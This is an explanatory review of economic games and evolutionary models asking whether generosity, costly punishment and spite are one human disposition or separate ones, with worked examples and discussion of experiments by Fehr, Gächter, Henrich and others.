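# Costly punishment, retaliation and spite as dispositions separate from generosity and cooperation

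## The games and the terms

Costly punishment means paying to reduce what another person has. Economists, psychologists and biologists study it with small games that strangers play for real money. They measure generosity with the same kind of game, often with the same people, so they can test whether sharing predicts retaliation. It might, because a person who splits a windfall with a stranger presumably cares about fairness and so might pay to get back at a cheat. But a generous person might also let the cheat go. Some people also pay to hurt a stranger who has done nothing to them, and any account of how generosity relates to punishment has to include them.

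### Games in which people give

The dictator game is the simplest measure of generosity. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. The players are anonymous and meet once, so a dictator who cares only about money passes nothing, and any money passed counts as giving. However, the dictator cannot take money away from the recipient, so someone who is indifferent to the recipient and someone who would enjoy seeing the recipient lose money both keep everything.

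In the trust game, an investor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor sends 10 and the experimenter triples it, the trustee receives 30 and could return 15, which would leave both better off. Returning money is a form of giving called positive reciprocity, a willingness to repay kindness at a cost. Sending money is harder to classify, because the investor may just be betting on a profit.

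The public goods game involves a whole group. Each of $n$ players holds an endowment $E$ and decides how much to contribute to a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by a number $b$, larger than 1 and smaller than $n$, and divides the result equally among all the players, including any who contributed nothing. A player who contributes $c_i$ therefore ends with

$$\pi_i = E - c_i + \frac{b}{n}\sum_j c_j$$

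Each point contributed returns less than a point to the contributor, since $b/n$ is less than 1, but the group gains, since $b$ is more than 1. Contributing counts as giving, and keeping one's points while others contribute is free riding. Fehr and Fischbacher point out in *Social norms and human cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma is the special case with two players who each contribute either everything (cooperate) or nothing (defect). If each player starts with 10 points and $b = 1.6$, two cooperators end with 16 each and two defectors with 10 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator ends with 18 and leaves the cooperator with 8.

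Defection hurts the other player, but it also increases the defector's own payoff, so it is no evidence that the defector wanted the other to lose. An experimenter can detect a wish to harm only when harming the other player lowers the player's own payoff.

### Games in which people pay to harm

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money and the responder can veto the split, leaving both with nothing. The offer is a doubtful measure of generosity, since a selfish proposer who fears rejection will also offer something. Rejection is the harming choice, and how much it costs each player depends on the offer. A responder who rejects 10 out of 100 pays a fee of 10 to impose a fine of 90 on the proposer, a ratio of 1:9. Rejecting 40 costs the responder 40 and the proposer only 60, and rejecting an offer of zero costs the responder nothing. In *Costly Punishment Across Human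 Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues ran the game in 15 populations on five continents and found that 56.5% of responders would reject a tenth of the stake, the lowest offer that costs anything to refuse. In 6 of the 14 non-student populations, some people also rejected offers of more than half, and did so more often as the offers grew, so not all rejections punish a stingy proposer.

In third-party punishment games, an observer watches other people play and can pay to reduce a player's payoff. Henrich and colleagues gave the observer half as much as the dictator had to divide. If the dictator keeps 90 out of 100 and gives the recipient 10, the observer can pay 10 out of 50 to remove 30 from the dictator. The dictator then has 60, the recipient 10 and the observer 40. Punishing leaves the observer poorer and the recipient no richer, even though the dictator's split had not harmed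 the observer. Fehr and Fischbacher describe a similar game in which the observer watches a prisoner's dilemma and can pay to fine a defector.

Experimenters can also add a punishment stage to the public goods game. Players see what the others contributed, then decide whether to pay to reduce the earnings of any of them. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. A player could assign each other member up to ten deduction points per round, and each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. Players did not learn who had punished them.

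In money-burning games, players can harm each other without any prior offence to punish. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) introduced a version in which two players hold the same amount of money and simultaneously decide whether to pay to reduce the other's payoff. Neither can give money, so the kindest choice is to leave the other player alone. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001), a majority of subjects gave up some of their own money to destroy someone else's. *The pleasure of being nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2009) found that players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions when they had no retaliation to fear. Abbink and Sadrieh, quoted in Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016), say that burning money in their game brings no material gain, punishes no wrong and reduces no inequality. The wish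 to come out ahead remains a possible motive, because players who start with equal amounts end up unequal if only one of them burns money.

### A worked example

In the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues used, four players start with 20 points each. With $b = 1.6$, each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every player. If all four contribute everything, they end with 32 each, and if nobody contributes, they each keep their 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the project pays each player 0.4 × 60 = 24. The three contributors end with 24, and the fourth, who still has his 20, ends with 44.

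One of the contributors can now punish him. The table gives her payoff and his for several choices she might make.

| Her choice | Her payoff | His payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 24 | 44 | 20 |
| Pays 5 at 1:3 | 19 | 29 | 10 |
| Pays 10 at 1:3 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Pays 5 at 1:1 | 19 | 39 | 20 |

If she pays 5 points to remove 15 of his, she repays a wrong, since he profited from her contribution and put in nothing himself. She may also deter him. He would have earned 32 by contributing, so keeping his points brought him an extra 12, and the 15-point fine exceeds that gain. If he contributes in the next round, she earns 32 instead of 24, which recovers her 5 points with 3 to spare. The payment also halves the gap between them. The data look the same whether she wanted revenge, better behaviour next time or just to be less far behind him.

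Changing the rules can exclude some of these readings. If the two never meet again, she cannot profit from his reform. If the ratio is 1:1, the gap stays at 20 however much she spends, and her payoff falls as a proportion of his, so a contributor who still punishes at 1:1 is not paying to narrow the gap. People do punish on those terms, according to Fehr and Fischbacher. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, add that punishment of people who behaved well becomes extremely rare at 1:1, which suggests that the ratio matters more to some punishers than to others. Her position relative to the other two contributors matters too. They paid no fee and still have 24, so by narrowing the gap with the free rider she has fallen 5 points behind them.

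### What the terms mean

"Costly punishment" refers to an act, whatever its motive. Biologists often define punishment more narrowly. In Clutton-Brock and Parker's classic definition, as Raihani and Bshary describe it, one individual cheats, the victim gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the cheat's, and the cheat then cooperates more, which benefits the punisher. Under that definition, nobody could tell whether the contributor in the example had punished anyone until the next round was over. Some authors instead count withholding help as punishment even when the person withholding it loses nothing. Raihani and Bshary do not, because it is easy to explain why people would do something that loses them nothing, and the puzzle is why anyone punishes at a loss.

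Negative reciprocity is a willingness to harm someone because that person acted unkindly, and retaliation is acting on that willingness. Spite doesn't require unkindness from the target, because a spiteful person values another's loss for its own sake and so will give something up to cause it without material gain. Evolutionary biologists also use the word for an act that lowers the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the target, whether or not the actor enjoys the harm. Spite can be hard to identify because a rival's loss can also be an advantage for oneself. Raihani and Bshary argue that much behaviour that looks spiteful is competitive, because it improves the punisher's payoff relative to the target's.

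Antisocial punishment is defined by its target, and means costly punishment of people who contributed or did no harm. Herrmann and colleagues count every case in which the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Their definition therefore includes one free rider fining another, which is perhaps wider than the name suggests. Antisocial punishment can also be retaliation, even when the targets behaved well by any ordinary standard. For example, a free rider who loses points in one round may take points off the biggest contributors in the next because he guesses that they were responsible.

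The same overlap turns up in money burning. The formal model in *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* has one term for spite and another for reciprocity. A player either burns ($x = 1$) or does not ($x = 0$), burning costs $c$, and $\alpha$ is the probability that the player attaches to being burned by the partner. The part of the player's utility that depends on the choice is

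$$(S + R\alpha - c)\,x$$

where $S$ is the satisfaction of destroying and $R$ the wish to pay back a partner who destroys. The player burns if $S + R\alpha$ exceeds $c$. Let the cost be 2. A player with $S = 3$ and $R = 0$ burns regardless of what she expects. A player with $S = 0$ and $R = 3$ has no spite in her at all, and she burns too if she thinks the chance of an attack is above two thirds. To tell these players apart, an experimenter has to find out what they expect, or change it.

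Another approach is to look at how the same people behave in other games. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (2017), Yamagishi, Li and colleagues had 453 residents of the Tokyo suburbs play the ultimatum game, a third-party punishment game and seven games that measured how prosocial they were. In the ultimatum game, 263 of them rejected at least one unfair offer. Of these, 144 also paid to punish unfair dictators as third parties, and 119 did not. On a scale with an average of zero, the 144 scored 0.35 for prosocial behaviour and the 119 scored −0.33. Taken together, the rejecters were about as prosocial as everyone else. So two quite different groups rejected unfair offers, and Yamagishi and colleagues call them altruistic and spiteful punishers. The label "spiteful" seems to go further than the evidence, because the 119 would also include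 people who show negative reciprocity, meaning they hit back when wronged, but have no interest in policing strangers.

### Correlations, factors and loadings

Researchers usually test whether people who give more also punish more by calculating a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1 the two measures rise in perfect step, at −1 one falls as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. In the Norwegian data in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, giving in the dictator game has a correlation of 0.22 with contributions in the public goods game and 0.04 with punishment. The first correlation is modest, since 0.22 squared is about 5%. The second is close to zero, but it is based on 211 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about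 −0.1 to 0.17.

Henrich and colleagues found that populations that punished more also gave more in the dictator game. This correlation is between population averages, so it could hold even if the givers and the punishers within each population were different people.

Twelve measures of behaviour in games yield 66 correlations. Factor analysis summarises them by looking for a few unobserved dimensions, called factors, that would account for which behaviours vary together. A behaviour's loading on a factor measures how closely it follows that factor. If the factors are uncorrelated with each other, the loading is the correlation between the behaviour and the factor. Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2017), in *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, applied this method to twelve measures from 198 adults and settled on two factors, which they named cooperation and punishment.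 Giving in the dictator game loads 0.60 on cooperation and 0.04 on punishment, while punishment by the victim of a low transfer loads −0.05 and 0.84. Multiplying two behaviours' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation that the factors imply between them. For these two behaviours, it is 0.60 × (−0.05) + 0.04 × 0.84, or practically zero. For giving in the dictator game and returning money in the trust game, which loads 0.60 and −0.03, it is about 0.36.

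Researchers choose the names of factors, and a name may not fit every measure that loads on the factor. Refusals in the impunity game load 0.44 on the punishment factor, even though they take nothing from anyone else. A responder who refuses an offer loses it, and the proposer keeps his share. The two factors together capture only a third of the variation in the twelve measures. Chierchia and colleagues left money burning out of the twelve because its loadings changed with the treatment, which had put some participants in a caring frame of mind and others in a powerful one before they played. Their result is therefore evidence about giving and punishing, but hardly at all about spite.

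There are three main views of how giving, punishment and spite are related, and they predict different results. One is that giving and punishing are a single trait, strong reciprocity, which leads people to cooperate if others do and punish those who do not, at a cost to themselves and without expecting repayment. If so, generous people should also be the ones who pay to punish free riders. A second view treats giving and punishing as separate dispositions, in which case the correlation between them should be near zero and the games should split into two factors. The third view, which could be true alongside either of the others, places spite at the low end of altruism, on a scale of how much weight a person puts on someone else's payoff. That weight can be positive, zero or negative, so the people who give least should be the most willing to burn other people's money. The dictator game cannot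 test this alone because players cannot give less than zero. A better test is a choice like the one in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), where participants picked an action towards an anonymous partner from the full range of social behaviour, including spite.

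## The view that giving and punishing are one trait

The best-developed case for expecting generous people to punish is strong reciprocity, a theory developed by Ernst Fehr, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Gintis, Bowles and colleagues (2003) use it in *Explaining altruistic behavior in humans* to explain why people cooperate and punish even when they are unlikely to gain anything in return. Fehr and Gächter (1999) describe American drivers who got into fistfights with people who cut into petrol queues during the 1979 oil crisis. A driver who throws a punch probably won't meet the queue-jumper again, so he has little to gain from punishing him. However, nothing in the story suggests that the drivers who fought were unusually generous, which the theory also requires.

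On this view, a preference for fairness leads people both to give and to punish. Someone who thinks everyone should carry a fair share of a common burden will contribute if she expects others to, because she doesn't want to exploit them. She also hates being the "sucker" who contributes while others keep their money, so she will pay to punish them. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter conjecture that a substantial number of people are like this and that others are purely selfish. Their evidence that many people cooperate if others do comes from trust games, and their evidence that many people punish unfairness comes from ultimatum games, which leaves open whether these are the same people.

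### Why cooperators would need to punish

Without punishment, cooperation in public goods games tends to collapse. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60% of the endowment, but 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round. Selfish players only partly explain the decline. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes it to imperfect conditional cooperation, meaning that many people want to contribute when others do, but somewhat less than the others. If everyone starts by contributing 10 tokens and then gives 80% of the previous round's average, each person gives only 1.3 tokens by the tenth round, even though nobody set out to free ride.

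A conditional cooperator who can respond to free riding only by contributing less also hurts the other cooperators, whereas a fine hurts only the free rider. If enough people are willing to impose fines, free riding becomes unprofitable and even selfish people contribute. But it is hard to explain how punishing could evolve, because punishers bear a loss while everyone in the group benefits. People who contribute and leave the punishing to others would be expected to do better than the punishers.

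Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, answer with a model of competition between groups. It has three types of people. Contributors pay a cost $c$ to produce a benefit $b$, which the whole group shares. Free riders pay nothing. Punishers contribute and then also pay to fine every free rider in the group. If $x$ is the proportion of contributors and $y$ the proportion of punishers, the payoffs are

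$$\text{contributor: } b(x+y) - c$$

$$\text{free rider: } b(x+y) - py$$

$$\text{punisher: } b(x+y) - c - k(1-x-y)$$

where $p$ is the fine a free rider would suffer if everyone else punished, and $k$ is the fee a punisher would pay if everyone else were a free rider.

If $c = 2$, $p = 8$ and $k = 2$, a contributor in a group without punishers ends up 2 behind a free rider, however many contributors there are. With punishers, contributors do better than free riders once $py$ exceeds $c$, which happens when more than a quarter of the group punishes. A punisher's disadvantage relative to a contributor who never punishes shrinks as free riders become scarce. It is 1 when half the group free rides, 0.04 when 2% do, and zero when nobody does.

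This asymmetry matters when groups compete. In the model, people tend to copy whoever around them is doing better, and more cooperative groups tend to defeat and replace less cooperative ones. If nobody punishes, free riding spreads quickly inside every group. Competition between groups can offset that only if the groups differ a lot in how cooperative they are, and chance produces large differences only when groups are small. Earlier models had therefore implied that altruism among unrelated people could last only in small groups. In a group with plenty of punishers, however, free riders do worse than their neighbours, so people stop copying them and the group stays cooperative even if it is large. Contributors who never punish still replace punishers, but so slowly that occasional victories over less cooperative groups can make up for the loss.

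Punishers do worse when they are rare. In a group made up almost entirely of free riders, a lone punisher loses 2 by contributing and nearly 2 more by punishing, yet barely lowers anyone else's payoff. In *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, Bowles and Gintis (2003) simulated conditions that humans may have faced in the 100,000 years before they domesticated plants and animals. They found that strong reciprocators were very likely to spread from small initial numbers, and that all three of their types, including people who cooperate without punishing, could persist together.

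The models make a good case that a disposition to both give and punish could survive. They are weaker evidence that the two behaviours go together, because the modellers assumed that they do. In Boyd and colleagues' model, punishers contribute by definition, and no type free rides and still punishes. Within any group that has free riders, someone who contributes but never punishes earns more than someone who does both. Pressure within the group therefore favours separating the two behaviours, and competition between groups has to work against it.

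### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

In early 1996, Fehr and Gächter ran a public goods game with 112 students in Zurich, using the same group size, endowment and returns as in the earlier worked example. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and some played the punishment rounds first while others played them second. In the "partners" treatment, groups stayed the same for all ten rounds, while in the "strangers" treatment the computer reshuffled them every round.

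Each punishment point destroyed 10% of what the target had earned in that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five points to the same person cost 9, and ten cost 30. Players saw a list of what each group member had contributed, but the computer reordered it every round, so nobody could build a reputation or punish a particular person for an earlier offence. Players also knew which round was last. A selfish player would never punish in that round, and among strangers would have almost no reason to punish at all.

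People punished anyway, and contributions rose sharply. The table gives the average contribution out of 20.

| | Strangers | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds, no punishment | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| All rounds, punishment possible | 11.5 | 17.0 |
| Last round, no punishment | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Last round, punishment possible | 12.3 | 18.2 |

Among partners, 82.5% contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. One group went from four complete free riders to four full contributors. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available, before anyone had paid a fine, so players evidently expected others to use it. Fehr and Gächter also ran a version in which no two players met twice, and the results did not differ significantly.

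The punishment fell mainly on free riders. A player received about 0.24 extra points among strangers, and 0.42 among partners, for each token his contribution fell below the others' average. Partners who were at least 14 tokens short received 6.8 points on average, which took away about two thirds of their earnings for the round. Contributing more than average made no significant difference to the points a player received, though some high contributors were punished. The punishment also raised contributions. When partners who had held something back received points, they contributed more in the next round 89% of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

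At first the groups lost more from the fees and fines than they gained from the extra cooperation. Partners came out ahead from the fourth round, and strangers only in the last two. That fits the idea that punishment is expensive while free riders are common and becomes cheap once the threat is credible. Anger seems to make the threat credible. In the 1999 version of their paper, Fehr and Gächter report that free riding caused strong negative emotions among cooperators, which were stronger the further the free rider fell below the group's standard.

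In this experiment's worked example, the free rider had 44 tokens and each contributor had 24, so a one-token fee would destroy 4.4 of the free rider's tokens but only 2.4 of a contributor's. Even someone who just liked hurting people would therefore do more damage per token by punishing the free rider. Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment used a fixed ratio instead. According to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, players were again in groups of four with 20 units each, and every unit a punisher paid removed three from the target. Contributions rose from trial to trial when players could punish and fell when they could not. No two players met more than once, so punishers could not profit from the improved behaviour their punishment produced.

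Neither pure selfishness nor pure altruism easily explains these results. As Fehr and Gächter point out, a pure altruist would never pay to make someone else poorer. But the results don't establish that the generous people did the punishing. The analysis published in 2000 relates the points a player received to that player's contribution, and includes little about who assigned them. One habitual punisher and three people who were afraid of him could produce the same rise in contributions as four strong reciprocators.

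In the 2002 experiment, most of the fines came from people who had contributed more than average and fell on people who had contributed less, as the theory predicts. But the structure of the game partly produces this pattern, because a high contributor has more people below her to punish, and the lowest contributor in a group has none. Contributions are also a poor guide to generosity once people fear a fine. In the 2000 experiment, players who had contributed nothing in more than half of the rounds without punishment gave 10 to 12 tokens more when punishment was possible, so an observer who saw only those later rounds might take them for cooperators.

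### Societies that punish more and give more

The cross-cultural evidence comes from Henrich and colleagues, whose 1,762 participants included foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and fishing communities in Colombia. The stake was a day's local wage. The researchers expected generosity and punishment to go together because of the models described above. If punishment keeps norms of sharing stable, societies that punish more should also have stronger norms of sharing.

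Willingness to punish varied widely between populations. When a dictator gave nothing, about 28% of observers among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania were willing to pay a tenth of a day's wage to fine him, compared with over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. Henrich and colleagues worked out the lowest offer each observer would leave unpunished, then compared each population's average on this measure with its average gift in a separate dictator game.

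Populations with stricter observers gave more. If a population's threshold was higher by 10% of the stake, its average gift was higher by 1.7% of the stake. When the researchers weighted the populations by sample size and controlled for continent, the figure was 3.1% (95% confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 5.1%). The association is probably real, but it rests on at most 13 of the 15 populations, because the researchers left out the American students and one Siberian population did not play the punishment game.

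Two traits can be correlated across societies but uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, among the individuals within each society. Suppose that in one village a woman gives 10 and would pay 4 to punish a miser, while her neighbour gives 30 and would pay 2. In a second village, a man gives 40 and would pay 8, while his neighbour gives 60 and would pay 6. The first village averages 20 for giving and 3 for punishing, and the second averages 50 and 7, so the more generous village punishes more, even though the more generous person in each village punishes less.

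A village could easily have a strong norm of sharing that leads most people to give more, and a few stern people who enforce it but aren't especially generous themselves. Giving would then be high because punishment was common, as the theory predicts for societies, but the givers and the punishers would be different people. Henrich and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Differences between populations accounted for 38% of the variation in how strict observers were, so most of the variation was between people in the same population, and comparing population averages gives no information about it.

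### What the view predicts about individuals

If giving and punishing express one trait, then people who give more should also punish selfishness more than others in the same population. The relation need not be perfect, because the theory allows for people who cooperate but never punish. If a population contains equal numbers of strong reciprocators (who give and punish), cooperators (who only give) and selfish people (who do neither), the correlation between giving and punishing is 0.5. If cooperators make up 60% of the population and the other two types 20% each, the correlation falls to 0.25. It stays above zero as long as there are some strong reciprocators and some selfish people, and nobody punishes without giving.

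A fair test of whether giving and punishing are one trait has to measure giving in a game without punishment, because people may otherwise give only to avoid a fine. It also has to show everyone the same selfish act, so that generous people don't get more opportunities to punish. Henrich and colleagues' third-party game meets the second condition, because observers decided in advance how to respond to every possible offer. Both measures also have to be reliable, since random error in either one biases the correlation towards zero even if a single trait underlies both behaviours.

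The prediction fails if enough people punish selfishness without being generous themselves. Adding a fourth group of such people, the same size as the others, to the population with three equal groups lowers the correlation between giving and punishing from 0.5 to zero.

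## The view that giving and punishing are separate dispositions

Giving raises someone else's payoff and punishing lowers it. Both require a sacrifice, but that is a poor reason to expect the same motive behind them, since a man can give up an afternoon either to help his neighbour move house or to let down his neighbour's tyres. Someone who simply cares about other people's welfare should give more and, if anything, punish less. To expect generous people to punish, one has to assume a further motive that leads to both, such as the preference for fairness in the theory of strong reciprocity. The alternative is that people differ in how much they care about others and, independently, in how readily they hurt someone who offends them.

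Returning a kindness and punishing may feel different even when they cost the same. Guala, in *Reciprocity* (2012), uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Repaying cooperation with cooperation costs a player 1, because she gets 2 when she could have had 3. A cooperator whose partner defects can pay 1 to wipe out the defector's 3, which takes her from 0 to −1. The first cost is a missed gain and the second is a loss, and people tend to mind losses more. Guala therefore suspects that different psychological mechanisms govern positive and negative reciprocity, though he calls the evidence from brain research contradictory. Loss aversion would only explain why punishing is rarer than returning a kindness, and the same people might still do most of both.

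### Why a joined trait is unstable

The evolutionary argument for separation starts from the fee that punishers pay. In the earlier worked example, a contributor who paid 5 points to fine the free rider came out 3 points ahead if the fine made the free rider contribute in the next round. The other two contributors each came out 8 points ahead, because they benefited from that contribution without paying for the fine.

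Guala distinguishes absolute cost from relative cost, and the two differ in this example. The absolute cost is what the punisher loses after counting her own benefit, and here she loses nothing. The relative cost is how far she falls behind group members who let her do the punishing, and here it is 5, the same as the fee. A selfish person cares about the absolute cost, but selection within a group depends on the relative cost, because people copy those around them or leave more descendants than they do. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) describes how contributors who don't punish gradually displace those who do, and how free riders return once punishers are scarce. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem.

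Selection also acts against contributing, since a punisher who stops contributing saves 12 points a round, provided nobody fines her for it. Within the group, a person who both contributes and punishes therefore does worse than someone who does only one of the two.

Dreber and Rand, in a commentary published with Guala's article, complain that virtually all models of punishment let only cooperators punish and only defectors be punished. Rand and others had allowed every combination in a model where people interact and compete only with their neighbours, and the only strategy stable against all the others was to defect and then punish cooperators. That result depends on the set-up. In their model of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, evolution instead favoured players who respond to defection by withholding cooperation and never use costly punishment, so neither model favoured players who both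 cooperate and punish.

### Ways to keep the two together

Defenders of strong reciprocity have long known about the problem, and their main answer is competition between groups. Bowles, Boyd and colleagues, in their commentary on Guala, add that conformism and kinship can also keep punishers going, but usually only if punishers lose little by punishing. This happens when free riders are rare or many people share the work. In a model that Boyd, Gintis and Bowles published in 2010, people signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others have signalled too. The population can settle into a mixture of punishers and non-punishers in which most people cooperate. This solves the problem for the group, but many contributors never punish.

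Another answer is that selection cannot separate the two behaviours because they have a common source. If one gene affected both, or if parents taught "do your share and make others do theirs" as a single rule, the two would persist together as long as their combined benefits exceeded their combined losses. A contributor who lost 5 points by punishing might gain more than that because people prefer generous partners. Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing point out that behaviour in one kind of situation often goes with behaviour in quite different ones, in humans and other animals, and that such links can be useful even if one of the behaviours looks harmful on its own. However, their example is a person who behaves antisocially in a public goods game and is also keen to defend the group against outsiders, which would link fighting with not giving. Linkage could hold giving and punishing together,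 but this explanation needs evidence that those two behaviours are linked.

Contributors could also punish those who fail to punish. If each of the two bystanders in the example lost 6 points, they would lose more by standing by than by paying the 5-point fee. But at a 1:3 ratio, someone would have to pay 4 points to fine them both, and anyone who left that to others would save those 4 points. People also don't seem eager to punish non-punishers. Barclay cites an experiment he ran with Kiyonari in which participants did not do so.

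A reputation for punishing is a more promising way to recover the cost of punishment. In the worked example, a punisher recovers her fee if her reputation frightens one free rider into contributing. Raihani and Bshary describe an experiment by dos Santos and colleagues in which participants could punish partners who had refused to help them. Participants spent more on punishment when future partners would hear about it, and those partners were more likely to help someone known to punish.

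A punisher who contributes nothing benefits just as much from being feared. Generosity earns a different reputation from punishment. According to the anthropologist Wiessner, the Bushmen of the Kalahari revere people who are generous beyond what they owe, but despise frequent harsh punishers and call them a "biting thing". Reputation and the punishment of non-punishers can each explain why punishing survives, but of the answers considered here, only linkage explains why the same people would both give and punish.

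### One act with several uses

Raihani and Bshary help explain the separation by treating punishment as a tool that people use for several purposes, only one of which is to improve the target's behaviour. They therefore suggest defining punishment by the act alone. The table lists the main uses and, for each, a rule change that should discourage it.

| Use | How the punisher gains | What should discourage it |
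|---|---|---|
| Deterring the target | He treats her better next time | They will never meet again |
| Signalling to others | Onlookers think twice before cheating her | Nobody will find out |
| Levelling | She is no longer behind him | The fine is no larger than the fee |
| Competing | She gets ahead of a rival, or further ahead | The fine is no larger than the fee |

Punishing to level or compete can benefit the punisher even if the target's behaviour never changes. Suppose the contributor and the free rider both want the same plot of land, and each one's chance of getting it is proportional to their points. Before punishing, the contributor has 24 of their 68 points, which gives her a 35% chance. After she spends 5 points to remove 15 of the free rider's, she has 19 of 48, which gives her a 40% chance.

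If all four players want the land, however, punishing lowers her chance from 21% to 20%. The other contributors, who again gain from her fee, each go from 21% to 25%. Raihani and Bshary therefore expect competitive punishment to evolve where competition is local, because a rival's loss is then largely the punisher's gain. They also expect more of it when resources are scarce.

None of these uses requires the punisher to be generous. A free rider can want to frighten others into contributing, and someone competing for land can punish a rival who has done nothing wrong. Raihani and Bshary argue from experiments on motive that levelling and competing account for much of the punishment seen in laboratories. A weakness of their account is that one of the four uses will fit almost any result. The account is testable only if researchers say beforehand which use is at work and what should make the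 punishment stop.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

The theory that evolution joined giving and punishing relies heavily on the claim that costly punishment sustained cooperation among our ancestors. Guala disputes the evidence for that claim. He accepts that the experiments measure people's willingness to punish, which he calls the narrow reading, but rejects the wide reading, that they reproduce how people sustain cooperation in ordinary life. On his account, laboratory participants pay to punish because they usually have no other way to object and because the rules protect them from revenge.

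People in small societies do object to cheats, but mostly in ways that burden the punishers less. Guala retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's story of Cephu, an Mbuti hunter in central Congo who secretly set his net in front of everyone else's. The others laughed at him, told him he was free to leave, and took all his meat. They acted together, so nobody ran much risk, and they ate the meat, whereas a fine in the laboratory destroys money. Later, one of them took some food to Cephu's family. Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of criticism and punishment in Botswana, and 8% had bad consequences for the punishers, even when she counted damaged friendships and the loss of a group member. Only 2% involved a physical confrontation.

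Larger communities have often paid people to punish. From about 1200 to 1800, villages in Trentino, in northern Italy, adopted written charters for their common pastures. The guards who caught offenders kept a third of the fine. Arrangements like this also keep quarrels from spreading. In the few experiments that let targets retaliate, they do so for about a quarter of the fines, and punishment no longer improves cooperation.

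Bowles, Boyd and colleagues answer that costly punishment does occur in the field. Among the Turkana, herders in Kenya, men beat members of their own age group who desert or show cowardice on raids. Among the Aranda of central Australia, elders sent young men to execute offenders, and in two recorded cases the offender's relatives then killed the executioners. Guala replies that communities had organised the punishment in these cases, which usually reduces the burden on each person. He adds that nobody has measured whether the benefits of the resulting cooperation outweighed the harm from revenge.

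The same commentary defends the experiments by showing that they predict behaviour elsewhere. Brazilian fishermen who contributed more in a public goods game also cut larger holes in their shrimp traps, which let young shrimp escape and preserved the catch for everyone. This is good evidence that contributions in the game reflect cooperation outside it, but it doesn't show whether punishment in the game predicts punishment outside it.

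Gächter has a better explanation for the missing evidence, which is that effective punishment should be rare. In an experiment he describes, groups of three played for 50 rounds. They used 14% of their opportunities to punish in the first half and 5% in the second, when they contributed an average of 17.6 of their 20 points. Similar groups that could not punish contributed 6.4. An anthropologist who arrived in the second half would have seen a lot of cooperation and little punishment. Guala objects that a theory is hard to refute if it counts both the presence and the absence of punishment in its favour. Dreber and Rand add that punishment stays rare only while people make few mistakes. When people make more, punishers have to keep punishing at a loss to themselves.

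Both sides have few measurements. Casari, who studied the Trentino charters, reports that two people recently cut down 1,800 young grapevines there overnight, and offers this as a present-day case of costly punishment. Guala asks whether the culprits were enforcing a rule or were just jealous neighbours, and nobody knows. His critique removes much of the supposed historical evidence for a single trait, but it doesn't show that giving and punishing are independent in people today. Guala thinks strong reciprocity is a real motive and may lead people to set up institutions that punish at little cost.

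### What the view predicts

If giving and punishing are separate dispositions, the correlation between them should be close to zero, but people should still tend to behave consistently across games on each one. Without that consistency, the correlation could be low only because the measures are noisy. For example, if each measure correlates only 0.5 with itself when people repeat it, a true correlation of 0.5 between giving and punishing will appear as 0.25.

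Even with good measures, a correlation of zero between giving and punishing has more than one possible explanation. A population might contain generous people who punish to deter cheats and ungenerous people who punish to get ahead, in numbers that cancel out. Giving and punishing would then be related in opposite ways in the two groups, and the overall correlation would hide this. A zero correlation also does not settle why punishment evolved. Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'Antisocial' Punishers are One and the Same*, found that punishing was unrelated to contributing, but they note that a propensity to punish could still have evolved because it maintained cooperation, whatever motivates punishers now.

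The more demanding prediction is that giving and punishing have different causes. Giving should depend on things like how much the recipient needs the money and how much the giver cares about him. Punishing should depend on anger, the ratio of fee to fine, whether the punisher is behind, and whether the target can hit back. Power probably matters too. Von Rueden and Gurven report that among the Tsimane of Bolivia, the 10% of men with the most allies in their community arbitrated 66% of the disputes that went to a third party, presumably because few people dared to take revenge on them. If the causes do differ, a change that makes people more generous should have little effect on how much they punish, and a change in the fee or the risk of revenge should affect how much they punish but not how much they give.

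## The view that spite is the low end of altruism

The third view describes each person by a single number, the weight $w$ that she puts on another person's payoff. If she receives $x$ and the other person receives $y$, her utility is

$$x + w\,y$$

The weight is positive for an altruist, zero for a selfish person and negative for a spiteful one. A person with $w = -0.5$, for example, would pay up to 50 cents to destroy a stranger's dollar.

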